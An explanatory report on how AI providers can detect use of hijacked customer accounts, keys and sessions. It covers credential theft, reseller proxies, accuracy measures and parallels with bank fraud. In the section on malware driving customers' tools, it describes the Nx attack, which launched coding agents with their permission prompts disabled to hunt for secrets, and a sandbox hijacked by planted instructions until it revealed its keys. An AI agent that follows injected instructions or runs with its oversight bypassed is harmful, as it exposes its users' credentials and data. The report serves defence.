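# Detecting misuse of AI services run through hijacked legitimate accounts

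## What a hijacked AI account is

A hijacked AI account is a real customer's account, key or session that someone else uses without permission. Banks and online shops call this account takeover, to distinguish it from opening a false account. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their AI models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Each request identifies the customer, and the provider answers it, bills it and watches for misuse under that customer's name. The thief may run cyberattacks, resell the access or copy what the account holds, and the provider's records show all of this as the work of a customer with a clean past. Detection therefore means noticing that someone else is using a known customer's account, often while the real customer is still using it.

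### How a customer reaches the service

To a provider, an organization is the customer account that owns the keys, users and bill, whether the customer is one hobbyist or a company with thousands of staff. According to *Workspaces*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a customer can split an organization into up to 100 workspaces, such as one for testing and one for live products, and give each member a role that determines whether they can create keys.

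Most people use an AI service through a browser or an app. They log in once, perhaps with a second proof such as a code on a phone, and the service then stores a session token in the browser. The browser sends this token with every later request, which keeps the user signed in. The token is usually a string that the server looks up in its records, but some services use a JSON web token, which is signed and contains the user's permissions. Either kind can give access to whoever holds it. Okta, a company that sells login software, describes a thief who copies the token to another machine and replays it as effectively logged in without ever logging in. The thief never has to provide the second proof.

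Programs use an API key, a long secret string sent with each request so that the service can bill the key's owner. Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes several kinds. Requests made with a personal key are treated as its user's own, and the key stops working when that user leaves the organization. A service account key belongs to an identity that an administrator sets up for a machine or a shared job. Older workspace keys belong to no one and keep working after the employee who made them has left. Whoever creates a key chooses how long it lasts, from three hours to "Never". In June 2026 Anthropic gave all its platform customers an alternative to permanent keys, described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The customer's program proves its identity through the cloud platform it already runs on and gets a token that soon expires. This reduces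 the risk, but a thief who steals a permanent secret used one step earlier in the process can still obtain new tokens. Passwords, keys and tokens are all credentials, meaning anything that proves to a service who is calling.

Much of the traffic is automated. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands) or a browser, and each step can require another request to the model. Rate limits are high enough to allow this. Anthropic's standard tiers permit between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute on its newest models, and OpenAI's paid tiers permit between 5,000 and 15,000 on its leading ones. Thousands of calls from a rented server at three in the morning may therefore be what the customer intended.

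### Trust by history

A provider knows very little about a new customer, so it sets low limits at first. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organizations may start below the standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and their limits rise as they build a history of use. Anthropic's standard monthly spending caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000. OpenAI bases its tiers on total purchases. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer may use $500 a month after buying $5 of credit, $5,000 after buying $100, and $200,000 after buying $500.

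Anthropic also caps how quickly use may grow. At any moment, an organization can use up to its highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step, within its rate limit. A thief with a key from a busy company can therefore start near that company's peak instead of building up use gradually, as they would have to on a new account. Both providers set their limits on the organization, so a key leaked from a minor test project can use the whole organization's allowance unless the customer has set a lower limit for that project.

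Legitimate customers can get high spending limits without much difficulty, if $500 of purchases is enough to reach the top one, but approval for restricted work is harder to get. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals whom the company has vetted can use models such as Claude Mythos 5.1 and have fewer requests blocked by its safety classifiers, the programs that stop requests that look dangerous. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar program at OpenAI. A thief who takes over an approved account could inherit its approval. Both companies evidently see this danger. Anthropic makes API keys in the program's entry tier expire every seven days, and customers in that tier have until December 15, 2026 to stop using keys. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a passkey held on a physical device or return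 to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

So far this looks more like a foreseeable risk than a documented practice among thieves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of them involved the company's most capable classes of model, and it was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. One group did steal keys in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but every method it tried failed.

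The hijacker also gets access to the account's contents. OpenAI's stated reason for stronger protections in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) is that a ChatGPT account can gather sensitive personal and professional material over time and link to other tools. Ofonagoro, in *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*, writes that a company may notice the bill first, but the more important question is what else the thief could reach.

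### What hijacking is not

Three other kinds of abuse can produce similar traffic, and they call for different answers.

False sign-ups create accounts that never had an honest owner. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) treats them as a separate scheme from account takeover. Kirk's team at Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at one AI video company within a month, all from 251 internet addresses. These accounts have no past behaviour for a detector to compare new activity with, so the useful clues are in the sign-up. The provider can also close them without locking out an innocent customer.

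A dishonest customer owns the account and abuses it, or sells access to others. OpenAI bars its vetted cyber customers from reselling their access or passing it on to outside users. A sold key and a stolen key can look the same in the provider's logs, because in both cases strangers' requests appear where one company's requests used to be. The difference is whether the owner agreed, which the provider may not be able to tell from the requests alone.

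Insiders are harder to classify. An employee who runs a private business on the company's key is misusing it but not hijacking the account, because they are still allowed to hold the credential. The employer can usually spot this more easily than the provider because it knows what the job involves. A former employee who keeps using an old workspace key is hijacking the account, even though the key and the person are the same as before, because their permission has ended.

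The categories overlap in the resale market. A reseller proxy, or transfer station, sells cheap access to AI models by routing many buyers' requests through a pool of accounts or keys, which are often stolen. Some of these services run on free trial credits, but Anthropic writes that fraudulent resellers increasingly rely on stolen access.

### How thieves get the credentials

Infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer, are a main source of stolen session tokens. They often arrive inside something the victim wanted, such as a doctored copy of a strategy game in one of Okta's examples. Criminals sell the stolen data as "logs", with one bundle per machine. Okta reports that newer infostealers search specifically for strings formatted like Anthropic or OpenAI keys and for the settings files of AI tools.

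API keys often leak without any malware, for example when a developer pastes a key into a program to get it working and later publishes the program. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such mistakes, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). However, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a vendor's count depends on what its scanner covers and how it treats duplicates, and that finding a secret does not show that it still worked or that anyone exploited it.

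Smaller studies have examined particular places where keys leak. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identified 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular online services, not just AI ones, exposed on web pages. About half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers sent warnings. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) looked at the small AI apps that people publish on sites such as Hugging Face and found 3,418 different leaked tokens, including OpenAI keys, across 4,846 apps. It found hundreds more in the apps' container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It also found 138 apps that recorded credentials, including OpenAI keys, in their logs of what users typed, so even a careful customer can lose a key by trusting someone else's app. Criminals run these searches too, and Anthropic describes one operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets.

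Phishing, in which a fake message or login page tricks someone into giving up access, can give a thief more than a single key. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a thief with a privileged developer's login can create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts, so cancelling one key achieves little. Poisoned software packages can steal credentials on a larger scale. Developers build programs out of free components from public libraries such as npm, and a malicious component can copy the credentials on a developer's machine and then insert itself into whatever that developer publishes next. Unit 42 thinks the credentials stolen in recent campaigns like this could supply resellers for years.

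False resellers also steal credentials from people looking for discounts. Anthropic describes websites that offered discounted access to several AI models and asked visitors to install an app, in some cases a fake copy of its coding agent Claude Code. The app collected every credential on the machine and stayed installed, so when a provider reset a stolen session, the thief received the new one.

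Thieves also take keys from companies they have already broken into. In the thefts that Anthropic traced to the extortion group ShinyHunters, every key came from a customer's systems, not Anthropic's. A provider can't see this kind of theft, so its first chance to notice is when the thief starts sending requests. That can happen quickly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station was running on exposed credentials within minutes.

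### What one dump of stolen data contains

Okta's researchers examined a batch of infostealer logs released for free on a Telegram channel on August 2, 2026. The logs covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The researchers found 561 different Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, or about 7%, and 164 of the tokens had not reached their expiry date when the logs were released. A scanning tool also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

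The count is good evidence that thieves give such credentials away as free samples, but not of much else. The 164 tokens had not passed their expiry dates, but Okta reports no attempt to log in with them. A provider may already have cancelled some, and others would fail because the customer accepts connections only from its own network. Okta's conclusion that many tokens were "still valid" therefore goes further than its method allows, except for the 24 keys. Its statement that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on Google logins, which open every Google service, not only its AI ones.

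One batch also cannot show what share of AI customers have had their credentials stolen, because it contains data only from infected machines. Sellers release free batches like this one to advertise paid ones, so it may not be typical of what they sell. No one knows how many of these accounts thieves later used.

According to Anthropic, a hijacked account benefits a thief in three ways at once. The thief can resell the credential, run work on an expensive model at someone else's expense, and hide behind the owner, because the activity is attributed to the owner. Kirk adds that this makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source. A provider can limit the losses from the first two with spending caps, but the third makes detection harder, because the thief benefits from every reason the provider has to trust the customer.

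### Four measures of accuracy

How good a detector is depends on four numbers, and AI providers publish almost none of them. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 1,000 accounts, thieves have hijacked 10 of them this month, and a detector produces the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent accounts | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are hijacked in the period, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of hijacked accounts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually hijacked, here 8 of 28, or about 29%.

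Recall and the false positive rate describe how the detector treats each kind of account. Precision depends on the base rate as well. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If the base rate falls to 1 account in 1,000, the same detector still flags 80% of hijacked accounts and about 2% of innocent ones, but its precision drops to roughly 4%. It flags about 25 innocent customers for each hijacking it finds.

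## List the attacks the detector must catch

A detector can have high overall recall and still miss every attack of one kind. Suppose that thieves were reselling access through eight of the ten hijacked accounts in the example above and using the other two to break into companies. A detector that checked only the accounts' bills could flag all eight resale accounts and miss both break-ins, for a recall of 80%. A provider therefore needs to know its recall for each kind of attack, which requires listing the attacks first.

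The credential is genuine in all five classes of attack below, so checking it again doesn't help. The attacks leave other traces, which differ by class. These can be in the network, device or program a request comes from; in the volume, cost and timing of use; in the content of the work; or in links to other accounts, such as a shared internet address or an identical prompt.

### Loud resale

A reseller proxy sits between a buyer and the AI provider. The buyer pays, often in cryptocurrency, and gets a key that works only on the reseller's server. When the buyer sends a prompt, the server picks a real credential from its pool, forwards the prompt to the provider under that credential, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the buyer's credit. When a credential is used up, the server switches to another. Anthropic describes resellers continually adding newly stolen keys and session tokens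 to replace the old ones.

The software for this is free and has legitimate uses. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarizes Matt Lenhard's finding that most resellers run one-api or its offshoot new-api, two programs that spread requests over several keys. According to Unit 42, the software also converts prompts to a standard format and routes each one to a model. A reseller can use this routing to cheat buyers by sending their prompts to a weaker model. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks sold "Claude" access that ran on a different company's model.

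Not every pool consists of stolen accounts. Kirk found a service named Poison Claude, with nearly 900 active users, that ran on $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud. Lenhard also found free trials, unprotected customer-support bots and stolen payment cards in use. A provider that finds a proxy may therefore find both fake and hijacked accounts behind the same server.

The best-documented theft on this scale appears in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It covers attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one reseller, Jet Night, sold unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in model costs.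 It also reports that one attack made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours.

Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, a Russian news report, connects the two figures to the same case, but that does not necessarily mean the full $1 million built up in those eight hours. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organizations. This suggests the bill grew over several days.

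Even the eight-hour burst of half a million calls averaged only about 1,040 a minute, a rate that a busy company's own programs could also reach. The victim's rate limits are not public, and they may not have slowed this thief at all.

This kind of resale is conspicuous because its pricing does little to limit use. A reseller that paid for its model use would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover a bill of $1 million. Jet Night's operators passed the cost to the victim, so they had little reason to discourage heavy use, and buyers on an unlimited plan had no reason to hold back.

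Other signs appear earlier and are harder to notice. Thieves test a stolen key by requesting an answer of at most one token (roughly a short word), which costs almost nothing and confirms that the key works. They may then try to widen their access. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, a group that Google calls UNC6993 tried to create more keys and switch on more services in its victims' cloud accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another thief repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around rate limits, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never switched on the AI service, so there was no normal use to compare with, but the first call was itself suspicious.

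Attackers often split the work between specialists. SecurityWeek describes an operation in which one part scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, a second tested them within two to eight hours, and a third sold access to more than 30 models. That operation used unprotected systems rather than hijacked accounts, but Google found a similar split around stolen credentials, with some groups breaking in and others handling the resale.

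Once resale begins, requests arrive from the reseller's server, volume jumps, and the content becomes a mix of different buyers' work. Much of that work is harmless because many buyers are developers who want cheap access, so a filter for dangerous requests would catch little of it. Network data can reveal more than the content does. For example, Unit 42 linked huge numbers of malicious calls to domains running new-api.

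A legitimate company that launches a popular chatbot can look like a reseller, because it also sends strangers' prompts through one key in fast-growing volume. Resale can also add little traffic to each stolen key. Unit 42 puts the traffic of transfer stations at tens of millions of calls a day. If a reseller spread ten million calls evenly over 5,000 stolen keys, each key would carry 2,000 extra calls a day, which a busy company might not notice.

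### Quiet attack work on a victim's key

A thief who uses a key for their own attacks doesn't have thousands of buyers to serve, so the account's bill may barely rise. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three such cases, labeled with the company's internal codes for groups that abuse its models.

The first, GTG-50014, involved suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Over about three weeks, they used one stolen key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service for blockchain applications and continue their attack on a nonprofit whose systems they had already entered. One of them also kept building a website for selling stolen payment-card records. The break-ins would stand out at most companies, but much of the work on the website would look like ordinary programming for an online shop.

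GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. It planted instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox (a closed environment for automated tests) that caused the sandbox to reveal its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The group's tools then switched automatically from its own keys to the stolen ones, and the group continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not specify how much of that campaign ran on stolen keys.

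The switch helps a detector because the job stops under one account and continues under another, with the same targets and perhaps the same tools. Comparing accounts could therefore expose a thief who would go unnoticed in either one alone. ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to a victim's AI keys when they found them during a break-in.

The attacker in GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist working alone in the spring of 2026, blended in more deliberately. The activist wrote a scanner that searched publicly available software containers for exposed keys and tested each one. A proxy then rotated requests among the working keys, which mixed the attacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The operation ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. It targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and breached at least 14. The attacker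 took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

Rotation helps the thief by keeping the increase in each account's traffic small. If an owner makes 20,000 requests a day and the thief adds 300, the total rises by 1.5%, which is well within the normal variation of most businesses. A daily spending alarm would go off only if the customer had set it so tightly that it also went off on ordinary busy days.

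These cases show that thieves can work this way for weeks, but they are poor evidence of how long such thefts usually last. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and it could only choose from thieves it had caught. It doesn't give request counts for the stolen keys or explain how it first noticed them.

The content of requests is the most promising signal here, because few companies suddenly start looking for ways to break into a retail chain. It is weaker when the account belongs to a security firm that clients pay to attack their systems, since the thief's requests then resemble the firm's own. The network address usually changes too, because the thief uses a different machine, but many customers run their programs on rented cloud servers whose addresses change often, so a new address is weak evidence by itself.

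### Replay of a consumer's login session

The owner of a personal subscription may never have created an API key, so the thief copies the login session. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes the usual tools. An "anti-detect" browser loads the stolen session and disguises the thief's device, while a proxy makes the connection appear to come from somewhere else. The thief can use a proxy near the victim to avoid an "impossible travel" alarm, which goes off when one account appears in two distant places within too short a time. Some sellers also advertise "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen session still works.

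Attackers have many sessions to try. Besides the Anthropic tokens, the batch of stolen data that Okta examined contained 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

In August 2026 Anthropic signed some Claude users out and notified them that infostealers had probably copied their sessions. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces parts of the notice. The malware was general-purpose and collected whatever it found, and someone only later began "picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected". Victims might have noticed that their usage allowance seemed to refill and then drain while they were away. Anthropic identified five families of malware on Windows and one on a small number of Macs, but the notice doesn't include the number of people affected or explain how Anthropic's systems found them.

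The notice also warns that a computer may have been infected for some time. This makes detection harder because weeks may pass between the theft and the first misuse, so a provider that looks for suspicious activity around the last login may find nothing. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* points out that ending the session does not solve the problem while the malware is still on the computer.

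A thief with a logged-in session and a saved card can buy extra usage before the account's prompts change. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves who buy gift subscriptions on the victim's card and resell the codes, without changing the username or password. The article draws partly on users' complaints, so it is better evidence that the method exists than of how common it is. A thief could also read old conversations without sending a prompt. A detector that examines only requests to the model would miss both the purchases and the reading.

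If the thief does use the model, the subscription's limits keep the volume down, so the account keeps reaching its allowance, as many enthusiastic customers' accounts do. Content is harder to judge than in a business account, because one person may ask about a recipe, a tax form and a programming error in the same evening. If the session is part of a reseller's pool, the requests should be even more varied, with several people's languages and projects mixed together.

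The best clue may be that two people are using the account at once: the owner is signed in on their own computer while a copy of the same session is active elsewhere. Okta recommends watching for this reuse. A disguised browser makes the copy harder to recognize, but the two uses still overlap.

### Use of a trusted partner's access

Some of the most valuable access belongs to a provider's chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to only about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

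One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg as reporting that the users relied on that person's access and on common internet research tools. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

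The story relies heavily on one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also received screenshots and a live demonstration. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the details in that response.

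Whether this counts as hijacking depends on the user. The contractor was entitled to some access, so their use is closer to insider misuse. The other forum members had no permission from anyone who could give it. If they all used one person's credentials, the provider's logs might not distinguish the contractor's activity from theirs.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group avoided cyberattacks and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. A filter for dangerous requests would not be expected to catch these. It would be more useful to check whether the work fits the purpose of the access. A partner given a scarce model to find security flaws has little obvious need to build simple websites with it. But testers do try trivial tasks, and a contractor that evaluates models might build websites all day,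 so such a mismatch would justify little more than asking the partner about it.

The other signals may have been weak too. If the group worked from inside the vendor's environment, its requests would have reached Anthropic from the vendor's usual systems. A few extra users would also have added little volume. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The vendor was better placed than Anthropic to notice, because it could compare the people using the model with the people assigned to it. Anthropic's public statement referred to a report claiming unauthorized access, but it is not known whether the company had noticed anything before journalists asked.

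Harmless requests don't prove that the person using an account is harmless. Anthropic writes that criminal groups now look for restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs, and GTG-50020 hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model. A thief who wants to keep such access has good reason to start with ordinary requests.

### Malware that drives the customer's own tools

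In the remaining class of attacks, malware on the customer's computer starts an AI tool that is already installed and logged in, then gives it instructions. The thief doesn't need to copy the credential off the machine.

The first known case began on August 26, 2025, at about 10:32 p.m. UTC, when someone published doctored versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the doctored versions stayed available for just over five hours. Nx had about 4 million downloads a week at the time, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025), so even a few hours could expose thousands of developers.

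Installing the malicious package automatically ran a script that checked the computer for three AI agents that developers run by typing commands: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. These agents normally ask the user before doing anything risky. The script started them with those questions turned off and told them to search the disk for sensitive files, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*. It then encoded the results and uploaded them to new public repositories, or storage folders, in the victim's own account on GitHub, a site where developers keep their code.

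Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that thousands of developer credentials were stolen. CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx npm package with 4.6M weekly downloads* reports that GitHub disabled the known repositories at 9:00 a.m. UTC on August 27. That was about ten and a half hours after the attack began and more than five hours after the doctored packages were removed.

Almost everything a provider would normally check was genuine, including the computer, its internet address, the installed program and the login. A rule that ties a session to one device would stop a thief from replaying the session elsewhere, but it would not help here. Request volume would also be a poor guide, because an agent needs few requests to search a disk compared with a day of programming.

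That leaves the content of the requests. An instruction to list every file that might hold a password or a cryptocurrency wallet is unusual, but security staff give similar instructions when they check their own machines for exposed secrets. Links between accounts are a stronger signal. The same script ran on every infected computer, so many unrelated customers should have sent very similar instructions within the same few hours. A provider could notice that pattern even if each request looked acceptable alone. None of these reports of the attack mentions whether Anthropic, Google or Amazon noticed the pattern.

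The case is more than a year old, and similar techniques have appeared since. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists attacks on customers' own AI agents through prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. The theft from the evaluation sandbox in GTG-50020 started that way. The customer's system carried out the thief's instructions first, and the stolen keys came afterwards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported malware using AI models in live operations by November 2025, although such malware can call a model through the attacker's own account, without hijacking a customer's.

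### How the classes compare

A stolen credential can move from one class of attack to another. Credentials that malware collects on a developer's machine may end up in a reseller's pool, and a buyer may use that pool for a break-in. A detector therefore has to judge current activity in an account, even when the leak's source is known.

The table shows how each class of attack relates to the four kinds of signal. Its entries are judgments based on the cases above, because no provider has published how often each signal appears in real hijackings.

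| Attack | Network and device | Volume | Content of the work | Links to other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud resale | Changes: requests come from the reseller's server | Jumps, unless the reseller spreads requests over many keys | Changes to a mixture of strangers' tasks, many of them harmless | Strong: pooled accounts share a server |
| Quiet attack work on a victim's key | Usually changes, but is hard to judge if the owner's addresses vary | Barely changes when the thief rotates keys | Changes to break-in work, mixed with ordinary programming | Useful: the same job may appear under several keys |
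| Replay of a consumer's session | Changes, but the thief can disguise both device and location | Rises to the plan's limit; purchases may rise instead | Changes if the thief resells access; no new prompts if they only read or buy | Useful if many stolen sessions feed one reseller |
| Use of a trusted partner's access | May stay genuine | Barely changes | Harmless, but may not fit the purpose of the access | Probably weak for a small group |
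| Malware that drives the customer's own tools | Stays genuine | Rises slightly and briefly | Changes to a search for secrets | Strong: many customers send similar instructions at once |

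## Borrow the bank's method and see where it stops fitting

Banks have long dealt with thieves who use genuine credentials, and they don't expect login checks to catch them all. They assess a customer's behaviour at login and again before a payment, then learn from customers' complaints. Suppose a thief has the online banking password of a customer called Maria and wants to send £2,800 of her savings to an account he controls. That is roughly the average loss in British cases of this kind.

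### One payment, from login to complaint

The thief enters the right password on his own laptop. The bank's software calculates a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is that someone other than Maria is using her account. It compares the laptop's operating system, browser and settings with those of devices Maria has used before. It also estimates the laptop's location from its internet address and checks whether the connection runs through a service that hides the user's location. Some banks also record typing and pointer movements, since a thief may paste in the password that Maria types in a familiar rhythm.

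In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which covers the British banking industry, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that behaviour can reveal a problem even when the credentials are valid. That is plausible, but both companies sell fraud detection to banks, and they give no error rates.

A new laptop is a weak reason to lock a customer out, so the bank may let the session continue and keep monitoring it. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers and divides the methods in the same way, into checks at login and continuous checks afterwards. The continuous methods all compare behaviour with a baseline, and an anomaly can suspend access until the user provides more proof of identity.

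The thief now adds a new payee and enters £2,800. The bank calculates a second score that also reflects whether Maria has paid this person before, how the amount compares with her usual payments, and how quickly one event followed another. A thief in a hurry might raise the transfer limit, add the payee and send the money within a few minutes of logging in.

A new payee added from a new device is much more suspicious than either event alone. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a bank with a million honest sessions in a day and 100 run by thieves.

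| What happens in the session | Honest sessions | Thieves' sessions | Share that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 20,000 | 80 | 0.4% |
| New payee | 30,000 | 70 | 0.2% |
| New device and new payee | 600 | 60 | 9% |
| New device and new payee within ten minutes | 100 | 50 | 33% |

Honest customers rarely use a new device and add a payee on the same day, but most thieves have to. The figure of 600 assumes that people with new devices add payees at the same rate as everyone else. If people often set up payees when they buy a new phone, the combination would be weaker evidence.

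Banks usually use both rules and a trained model to turn these inputs into decisions. A rule might hold any first payment above £1,000 to a payee added within the last hour. Staff can write a rule the day a new fraud appears and can explain it to a customer, but a thief who guesses the limit can send £999. A model learns from past payments the bank has marked as fraudulent or honest. It can combine many weak signs that nobody would think to write a rule about, but it needs examples first.

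One direct comparison of rules with a model comes from a security company rather than a bank. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) looked for people misusing CrowdStrike's security platform, for example by logging in as a customer and switching off the alarms. Over five months, investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from rules and 173 from a model. They found real abuse in 71 of the rule alerts (3.7% precision) and 23 of the model alerts (13.3% precision).

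The model wasted much less of the investigators' time. The rules still found three times as many real cases, partly because investigators reviewed eleven times as many alerts from the rules. The higher-priority rules had missed 19 of the 23 cases the model found, which is a good reason to run both the model and the rules.

If Maria's payment gets a high risk score, the bank can demand extra proof of identity, called a step-up check. It might send a code to the phone she registered years ago. In the European Union, the code for an online payment works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief can't get Maria to approve a small bill and then use the code to empty her account. He can still trick her into reading out the code for his own payment. UK Finance describes this kind of trick as a common way to get past card passcodes.

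The bank may also hold the payment for a person to review. The reviewer needs more than a score to know where to start, so the CrowdStrike system also lists what raised the score, such as a suspicious browser. Its investigators used these lists to find inputs that kept causing false alarms. A bank's reviewer can also phone Maria and ask about the payment.

Suppose the payment goes through anyway. Maria notices the missing money and complains, the bank investigates, and it marks the payment as fraud. That mark is a label, a known answer the model can learn from. Payments that nobody disputes eventually count as honest.

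Labels arrive late because a victim has to notice the loss and the bank has to confirm it. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), a study of payment fraud, measured one effect of this delay by testing ten institutions facing organized fraud rings. Of the 39 payments that came after another institution had already confirmed the ring, institutions working alone caught 19. Sharing the confirmations raised that to 28.

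### What European rules require

Payment companies in the EU have a legal duty to do much of this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires them to monitor payments for fraud and to consider what is typical of each customer's normal use of their credentials. Their systems must take at least five things into account:

- lists of compromised or stolen credentials
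- the amount of each payment
- known fraud methods
- signs of malware in the login session
- unusual use of any device or software that the company itself gave the customer

The monitoring article doesn't prescribe a type of model or set a minimum recall, but another part of the same rules gives companies a reason to detect fraud accurately. European payers normally have to pass strong customer authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. A company may skip this for an online payment that its analysis rates as low risk, but only up to €500 and only while its fraud rate stays low enough. A bank with a poor detector therefore has to put more of its customers through the extra authentication.

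According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud made up 0.08% to 0.09% of the value of online card payments that skipped the check on these grounds in 2024, compared with 0.091% for all online card payments. The exempted payments were thus about as risky as the average one, even though the customer had done nothing extra.

A proposed Payment Services Regulation would strengthen these duties. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a law-firm summary, it would require real-time monitoring of instant transfers and link refunds to failures to monitor. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. The regulation was not yet law when he wrote on November 2, because the European Parliament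 still had to hold its second reading. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

The proposal responds to fraud in which a swindler talks the real account holder into paying, so no account is hijacked. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, explains that the bank may identify the payer correctly in such cases. The closest parallel at an AI service is probably prompt injection, where the provider, like the bank, can question only the action because the user is genuine.

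### What banks catch

Maria's case is closest to the official British category of remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's account online, by phone or through an app and sends money out. UK Finance counted 37,646 cases in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Losses fell by 27% to £104.4 million, the lowest since 2014, so the average loss dropped from about £4,250 to about £2,770. Criminals also hijacked 82,030 card accounts, with losses of £37.8 million.

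Banks stopped another £240.2 million of attempted remote banking fraud, or 70p in every pound, up from 65p a year earlier. This rate is a share of the money, so a bank could reach 70% by stopping a few large thefts and missing many small ones. UK Finance also doesn't publish how many legitimate payments the banks held up, and without that number nobody can tell how good their detectors are.

In the European Economic Area, payment fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments that the EBA and ECB cover. Manipulated payers accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers. A takeover detector would find nothing in most of those cases, because the rightful owner sent the money.

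The same report shows that comparing fraud rates can be a misleading way to measure whether a security check works. Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it, but credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without. The EBA and ECB don't conclude that the check fails, since banks tend to apply it to riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. An AI provider could easily misjudge its own checks in the same way if it compared the accounts it had challenged with those it had left alone.

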